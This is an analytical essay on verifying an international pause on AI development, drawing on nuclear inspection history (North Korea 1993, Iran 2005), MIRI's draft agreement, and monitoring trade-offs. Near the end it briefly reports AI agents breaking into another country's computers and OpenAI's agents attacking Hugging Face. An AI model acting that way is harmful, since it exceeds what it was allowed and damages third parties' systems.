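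### Pledges that depend on competitors

AI companies have faced a version of the matching problem among themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment from a new version of its policy in February 2026.

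In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed its policy to match conduct it expected from competitors, before it could have seen any of them exploit a pause.

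Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It has committed to following those recommendations only "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic also announced it would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it. The July 2026 version of the policy still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

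People disagree about how large a change this was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that an early description of such commitments mentioned "escape clauses". Another replied that a promise to delay if necessary would be strange if it lapsed whenever other developers did not delay. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

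For a pause, the important question is what happens when a party cannot tell what the others are doing. Anthropic's conditional commitments bind it only if it is confident that its competitors are complying, so doubt releases it from them. Suppose two developers each follow a limit only if they are at least 90 per cent confident that the other is complying. If the evidence gives each only 85 per cent confidence, both carry on training, even though both are willing to comply. If each instead complied until defection seemed more likely than not, both would keep to the limit. The second rule is safer when everyone is honest, but it leaves an honest developer exposed in the 15 per cent of cases where the other is cheating.

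Companies can compare their released models to judge who is ahead, but a competitor's lead may consist of unreleased models, which they cannot compare.

### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different response for states. They fear that one country could come to dominate the rest by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would preventively sabotage a state that made an aggressive bid for such dominance, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They say the leading AI powers are already in this position and could make it more stable.

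Much of the criticism concerns how anyone would know when to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear line because everybody recognises a nuclear attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, deterrence by sabotage requires that rivals can monitor the forbidden activity. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI traces the idea back to a 2023 proposal to destroy rogue data centres from the air, which assumed a level of progress that others can detect and stop in time.

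In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a possible false alarm. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage its data centres, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. American agencies could also miss a new design that needed far fewer chips. Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials, though the company had released its earlier models openly. He adds that spying on a rival's project could help the spy's own country catch up, so the rival might treat it as hostile.

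Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without their proposal. They suggest watching for one threshold, the point at which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. Most projections, they write, allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

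The last reply is right about vague threats but does not answer the main objection. If a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, everyone would notice. Autonomous AI research, by contrast, would take place inside data centres that also serve customers, and the two uses would look much alike from outside. A vague line may still frighten a state that knows it is close to crossing it, but it does not help a rival find out whether the state has done so.

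Debs and Monteiro's argument raises a further difficulty, because an attacker loses little by using computer sabotage. In the earlier example, when the attacker lost less from an attack, more of the attacks made without evidence were mistakes. Sabotage also hurts the target less than a war does. If the target loses 2 from an attack instead of 10, the rival has to catch 58 per cent of secret programmes, up from 35 per cent, to deter them without attacking on suspicion. If it still catches only 30 per cent, it has to attack 53 per cent of the time when it has found nothing. A mistaken cyberattack would at least do much less harm than the invasion of Iraq did.

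Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, who argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could escalate gradually, and that a determined state would have to spend heavily on defending its project, which would slow it down. If the state also refused all demands for transparency, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions. This answer is plausible for a project that everybody knows about, but a covert defector would respond by hiding better.

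The threat also depends on how well developers protect their systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a narrow range in which security has to fall, strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for other governments to observe the projects and interfere with them. According to *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

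### Reassuring a rival that might attack

A leading state could also try to reduce its rivals' motive for attacking. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily make such a threat possible, but adversaries might attack because they fear it will.

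Gestures of goodwill do little to reassure rivals, even when they require a sacrifice. Suppose an American government must give up 5 to look peaceful, and an aggressive government could later gain 100 by dominating everyone else. The aggressive government would give up the 5 to avoid being attacked in the meantime, so its rivals would learn nothing from the gesture. A penalty that applied only if the government broke its word would be more convincing, but it would have to be larger than 100. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. They concede that there may be no penalty large enough, and that a later government could have different aims.

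The United States could instead build only AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help it dominate others. Its adversaries would then have to check every system they knew of. They would also have to be confident that no others existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about combining several weaker measures, because adversaries may already doubt that domination is possible and so need only a little reassurance. In the earlier example, if reassurance cut the rival's expected loss from a hidden programme from 12 to 6, the rival would tolerate a suspicion of 50 per cent instead of 25 before attacking. A state can therefore offset some doubt about whether it has a hidden programme by reassuring rivals more convincingly about how it would use one.

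A rival could get a similar result by making itself less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND, propose making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

### When a state matches in secret

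A government that suspected another member of breaking an AI pause could resume its own training openly or secretly. If it did so secretly, it would avoid sanctions and the blame for ending the pause, and members that were still complying would not speed up. In the earlier calculation, a frightened government's threshold for leaving a pause was 10 per cent. If leaving secretly harmed it only three-tenths as much as leaving openly, the threshold would fall to about 3 per cent. Governments might therefore secretly break a pause on evidence too weak to make them leave it openly.

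The other members would see no change. Suppose five states join a pause, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly resuming within a year, and monitors have a 30 per cent chance of catching each one that does. The chance of a year without any reports is 86 per cent, but in such a year there is a 31 per cent chance that at least one state has resumed. If governments with good intelligence tend to follow one another in resuming, several may have done so by then. The states that still comply would bear the burden of a pause that their strongest rivals had already left, and sanctions laws that require a public finding would not apply.

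Secret matching also makes it hard to say who broke the agreement. Suppose state A wrongly suspects B and resumes training. B's intelligence service finds out, and B resumes too. If monitors catch B first, B looks like the original defector. B will say it was only responding to A, but it may be unable to prove this without exposing its sources. A will say the same about B and may sincerely believe it. The dates of the 1998 nuclear tests were public, but the only record of who resumed training first would be inside two secret programmes.

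Other governments can correct a mistaken suspicion only if they hear about it. President Trump announced his testing order publicly, so experts could challenge his reasons the same week and his own officials could narrow its meaning, long before the United States was ready to test. Soviet officials kept their response to the supposed American biological programme secret. The United States and Britain learned how large the Soviet programme was after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and they pressed Moscow for visits to its laboratories. Alibek changed his mind during the return visit to American sites.

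## Creating a public signal by agreement

Ken Alibek learned that the United States had given up biological weapons through a visit arranged by the two governments. An agreement to pause AI training could require such visits from the start. It could oblige every member to admit inspectors at short notice, file declarations by fixed dates and account for its AI chips, and treat any failure to do so as a breach. Nobody would then have to prove a secret training run to establish a breach. As with a sanctions law that punishes refusal, the date of the breach and the state responsible would be clear. Unlike a nuclear test, a refusal would not demonstrate a capability, because it would not show what the inspectors would have found.

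*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions two ways to write such a rule. The agreement can define refusal as a violation in itself, or members can presume that a state that refuses is hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An innocent state that refused in order to protect military secrets would be guilty of a violation under the first rule, but under the second it could try to rebut the presumption.

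### North Korea in 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement, which let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites, came into force only in April 1992. In May, North Korea gave the agency a list of its nuclear material, including a little plutonium that it said it had extracted from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

By July the inspectors' samples contradicted this account. The plutonium and the leftover waste supposedly came from the same fuel, but they did not match. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that they were like two gloves from different pairs (IAEA 1993). There had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere, though he could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

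A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but extracting one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the agency looked for the waste. Another government had supplied satellite pictures of two suspicious sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. At one, officials had visited a building that their hosts said had one storey, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey. At the other, somebody had recently covered the ground with earth and planted trees.

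On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never done one at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. On 25 February the agency's board called access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

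The board made its decision on 1 April, 51 days after the request. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the board found that North Korea had broken its agreement by denying access, and that the agency was "not able to verify" that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It did not find that North Korea had a bomb, or even that it had hidden plutonium. American intelligence may later have overestimated the amount of hidden plutonium, but that would not change the board's findings.

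The procedure also reduced the problem of secret evidence. Board members saw the satellite pictures in a closed session, but the pictures only had to justify a request. Once North Korea refused, other governments could rely on the refusal, whatever they thought of the pictures.

The finding did not gain the inspectors access. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993 but imposed no penalty, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT. A year later it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang then made a deal possible. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in October 1994 in return for a promise of new power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on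 DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency was never able to verify the original list.

Those plants produced no new plutonium for eight years, which was a substantial result. The offer of reactors and the fear of war probably contributed more to it than the finding did, but the finding had brought the dispute before the Security Council while the facts about the plutonium were still in doubt.

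### Iran in 2005

The agency's finding against Iran concerned past conduct. In November 2003 its director general reported that Iran had for years failed to declare nuclear material, what it did with the material, and where it did so. The board did not call this non-compliance until 24 September 2005, more than 22 months later. The vote was 22 to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 members abstaining, including China and Russia. The resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), acknowledged good progress in correcting the breaches and said the board was "uncertain of Iran's motives".

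The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the resolution left the timing open. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* quotes the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, as saying that Iran was getting another chance to address the agency's concerns. The board sent the matter to the Council in February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment work, and the Council first imposed sanctions that December.

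The board had known since 2003 about the failures it cited. In the meantime, Britain, France and Germany had been negotiating with Iran, and Iran had restarted part of its uranium programme in August 2005. A procedural rule settled whether Iran was in breach, but governments still decided when to declare the breach, much as American presidents did when they certified Pakistan.

### Registering chips

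MIRI's draft agreement would apply the same approach to AI, with much tighter deadlines. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the current draft would ban using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval.

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into a declared site. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

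If inspectors counted fewer chips than the register listed, the shortfall would be a breach wherever the chips had gone. It could also give early warning, because a violator has to divert chips before it can train on them. The United States and China would both see the evidence, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* entitles them, but not the other members, to everything the monitoring body collects.

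Honest mistakes would cause gaps too. Suppose a country owns two million chips and cannot account for half a per cent of them. The 10,000 missing chips might be the result of bookkeeping errors, or they might be in a secret data centre. An agreement that treated every gap as a breach would constantly accuse honest countries, but one that tolerated gaps of half a per cent would let a cheat hide 10,000 chips. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about a day and a half and finish the frontier run in the earlier example in two years.

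### Demanding an inspection

A member that suspected a hidden site could complain to the state concerned, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The member could then ask for a challenge inspection. If the agreement's executive council approved, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. Each member could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

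Complaint, explanation and entry would take about six days, plus however long the council needed. A frontier run takes much longer than that, but a run that barely exceeds the limit may not. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a site with about 2,000 could do it in six days.

A bigger weakness is that the council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it can order an inspection only if both agree. Each could therefore veto inspections of its own sites. The other government could publicise the veto but could not call it a breach, because the agreement allows it. The procedure would then fail to create the intended signal in the two countries that matter most. In a later post, MIRI describes council members carrying out random inspections, which the consensus rule would not allow without the inspected government's consent.

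Other agreements require a vote to stop action rather than to start it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its inspections, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let a single participant restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month.

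A pause would produce a clearer signal under either rule. But the draft gives the two leading AI powers a veto because no agreement is viable without them, and they may refuse to join if they don't have one.

The draft deals better with two difficulties from the nuclear cases. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so members would not have to argue about motives, as states did over Iran. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and cooperate while the others made sure it could not go on to build superintelligence. North Korea's conduct in 1993 suggests that a state determined to leave might not cooperate, but the others would at least know that it was leaving.

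### Six ways to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and his co-authors describe six layers of verification that they think could each verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The third column of the table lists what could count as a procedural breach for each layer.

| Layer | How it would work | Possible breach | Who would see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
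| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Missing or altered records | Inspectors from both sides | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted check the data passing between chips | A tap that somebody disconnects | Inspectors from both sides | The strongest versions need new hardware |
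| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare total computing with declared work and rerun some of it | Computing that no declaration explains | Inspectors from both sides | Needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Punishing a whistleblower | Whoever receives the report | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Withholding a witness | The interviewers | People may lie successfully |
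| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Deliberate concealment from satellites | Usually one government | Others cannot easily check it |

The chip features, taps and meters could reveal a problem during a run, but taps and meters work only where somebody has installed them. The layers that depend on people need little preparation and could also expose a hidden site, though that might happen before its owner had trained anything there or years afterwards. Baker and his co-authors expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

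Having six layers makes silence more reassuring. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat, together they would catch 88 per cent. But if each also had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off for 47 per cent of honest states. If members initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance of cheating, and then learned only that at least one layer had raised an alarm, their estimate would rise to only 32 per cent.

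Inspectors could instead wait until at least two layers raised an alarm. They would then catch 58 per cent of cheats and accuse 11 per cent of honest states. The chance that an accused state was cheating would be about 56 per cent, which meets the "more likely than not" standard. Real layers would do worse, because a careful cheat would try to defeat all six at once.

### Making the breach come early

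Negotiators can also set a limit so low that a state breaks it long before it has anything dangerous. The 2015 deal with Iran did this for uranium. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent and keep 300 kilograms of it, and it limited the number of centrifuges. These limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors had to notice any cheating, and governments had to respond, within that year.

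A September 2026 proposal would apply the idea to an AI pause. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build gravely dangerous AI, meaning AI that can develop its own successors without people or help someone carry out a biological attack. Inspectors would look for the first breach of that cap, which would occur before the dangerous model existed.

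The proposal aims for an interval of three years because the estimate could be wrong. If the true interval were a third of the estimate, a three-year target would still give one year, while a one-year target would give only four months. If monitors had a 30 per cent chance each year of catching a secret programme, their chance of catching it would be 11 per cent within four months, 30 per cent within a year and 66 per cent within three years.

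Governments could lengthen the breakout time by restricting chips, models or both. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, governments could lower the permitted level and might order developers to destroy the weights of their best models. But nobody could confirm that a developer had deleted every copy, and lowering the permitted level below that of models anyone can already download would not be useful.

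Nobody can yet calculate a breakout time for AI with any confidence. Governments and independent analysts calculated Iran's breakout time from the centrifuge numbers and uranium stocks that inspectors reported. AI developers use each model to help build the next one, so the last stage of development may go much faster than the first, and nobody knows by how much.

Iran's record also shows that an early signal may not be enough. The United States left the deal in May 2018. In July 2019 inspectors confirmed that Iran had exceeded the 300-kilogram limit, and they reported further breaches over the next six years. Despite these warnings, governments never agreed on a response that stopped the enrichment.

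### The secrets that inspectors see

All of these proposals require states to let outsiders in, and states have often refused. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off. A government needs to see enough of a rival's activities to be sure that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. In 1999, for example, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

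The trade-off is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. Outsiders can count missile silos from above. But a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who check it may learn a company's commercial secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centres between these two cases. They are large and visible, but one site may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who check its training runs could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

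The condition for an agreement is simple to write down. Let a be the least access that would reassure one side, and b the most that the other can safely give. They can agree only if

a ≤ b.

Daley recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year as part of a complete nuclear test ban, while the Soviet Union offered three. With a at 7 and b at 3, no number was acceptable to both. They disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

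Daley argues that better technology can reduce a, the amount of monitoring a state needs, but may also reduce b, the amount its rival can safely allow. Software that can recognise a forbidden training run in a site's records can also use them to work out when a laboratory is experimenting or where its computers are unreliable. A state also has to worry about what a rival will learn in ten years from data the rival stores today. Suppose a government needs 40 hours of readings a week to feel reassured, and its rival can safely provide 60. If better software reduces the first figure to 20 but the second to 10, agreement becomes impossible even though monitoring has improved.

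Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's legislature then demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban debates, in which opponents emphasized that a blast could be muffled in a cavity. The method was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side could choose the assumptions that suited it.

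Daley does not show that b would fall faster than a, and the later history of nuclear testing is some evidence against it. As seismology improved, the superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons and signed a complete ban in 1996. But a seismometer in another country records little besides the explosion, whereas a meter inside a data centre records everything the site does. Daley's argument is therefore more convincing for taps and meters than for satellites.

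The trade-off also makes procedural breaches less useful as a public signal. If refusing an inspection always brings punishment, a state with secrets to protect may never sign. MIRI's draft would allow less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites, which might persuade such a state to join but might also show a cheating state where to hide a training run. The conference version of the draft states that verification could leak sensitive information, but that the risk is worth taking to prevent superintelligence.

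### Daley's remedies

Daley starts with a more modest agreement than a pause, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance but could keep training. This would protect both from surprise. It would appeal to them only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, since a leading country that expected this would have little reason to warn the other.

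He calls his main remedy filterability. Monitoring equipment should report whether a state complied and as little else as possible. The inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers would test how much a rival could learn by asking many questions or by combining the answers with other data.

He also wants independent teams to test possible ways of cheating, with agreed assumptions and published margins of error. A legislator who claimed that a rival could easily hide a training run would then have to address the test results. The details would stay secret so that they could not help anyone cheat.

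He recommends that both sides begin joint tests before they negotiate. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for the nuclear test ban and developed much of what became the ban's monitoring system, but it took two decades. AI would need much shorter cycles. The agreement would also need checks during training, because finding a run after its owner has copied the model is too late for a warning. Penalties would need to rise in steps, for example from extra inspections to a loss of market access.

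These remedies are mostly untested. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says this does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Governments would also have to trust the panel that ran the tests, and no device can limit what an intelligence agency learns elsewhere. He presents his measures as a way to slow the cycle of suspicion without ending it.

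### What existed by October 2026

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As of early October, the next exchange had not yet taken place and had a November deadline.

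The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers by accident. The two countries cannot use it to verify a pause, because they have not agreed to one and the channel carries only what a government chooses to report. Even a government that is willing to report may know too little. OpenAI, for example, took a week to trace July's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

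On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. If either company later shut its evaluators out, the evaluators could tell the public the same day, which would be a procedural signal much like North Korea's refusal.

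Evaluators inside a laboratory could learn far more about its training than analysts could from satellite images, but they would probably learn little about a secret site elsewhere. The pledges also bind only the companies that made them, and China has little reason to rely on evaluators invited by an American company. To verify a pause, evaluators would need both governments' trust, a limit to check and the right to inspect every large site.

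MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods says that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with current technology, if states let them in. MIRI does not expect governments to accept its whole proposed agreement at once. It suggests that the United States and China first open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later test verification together and agree on limits. The September announcement resembles the first of these steps.
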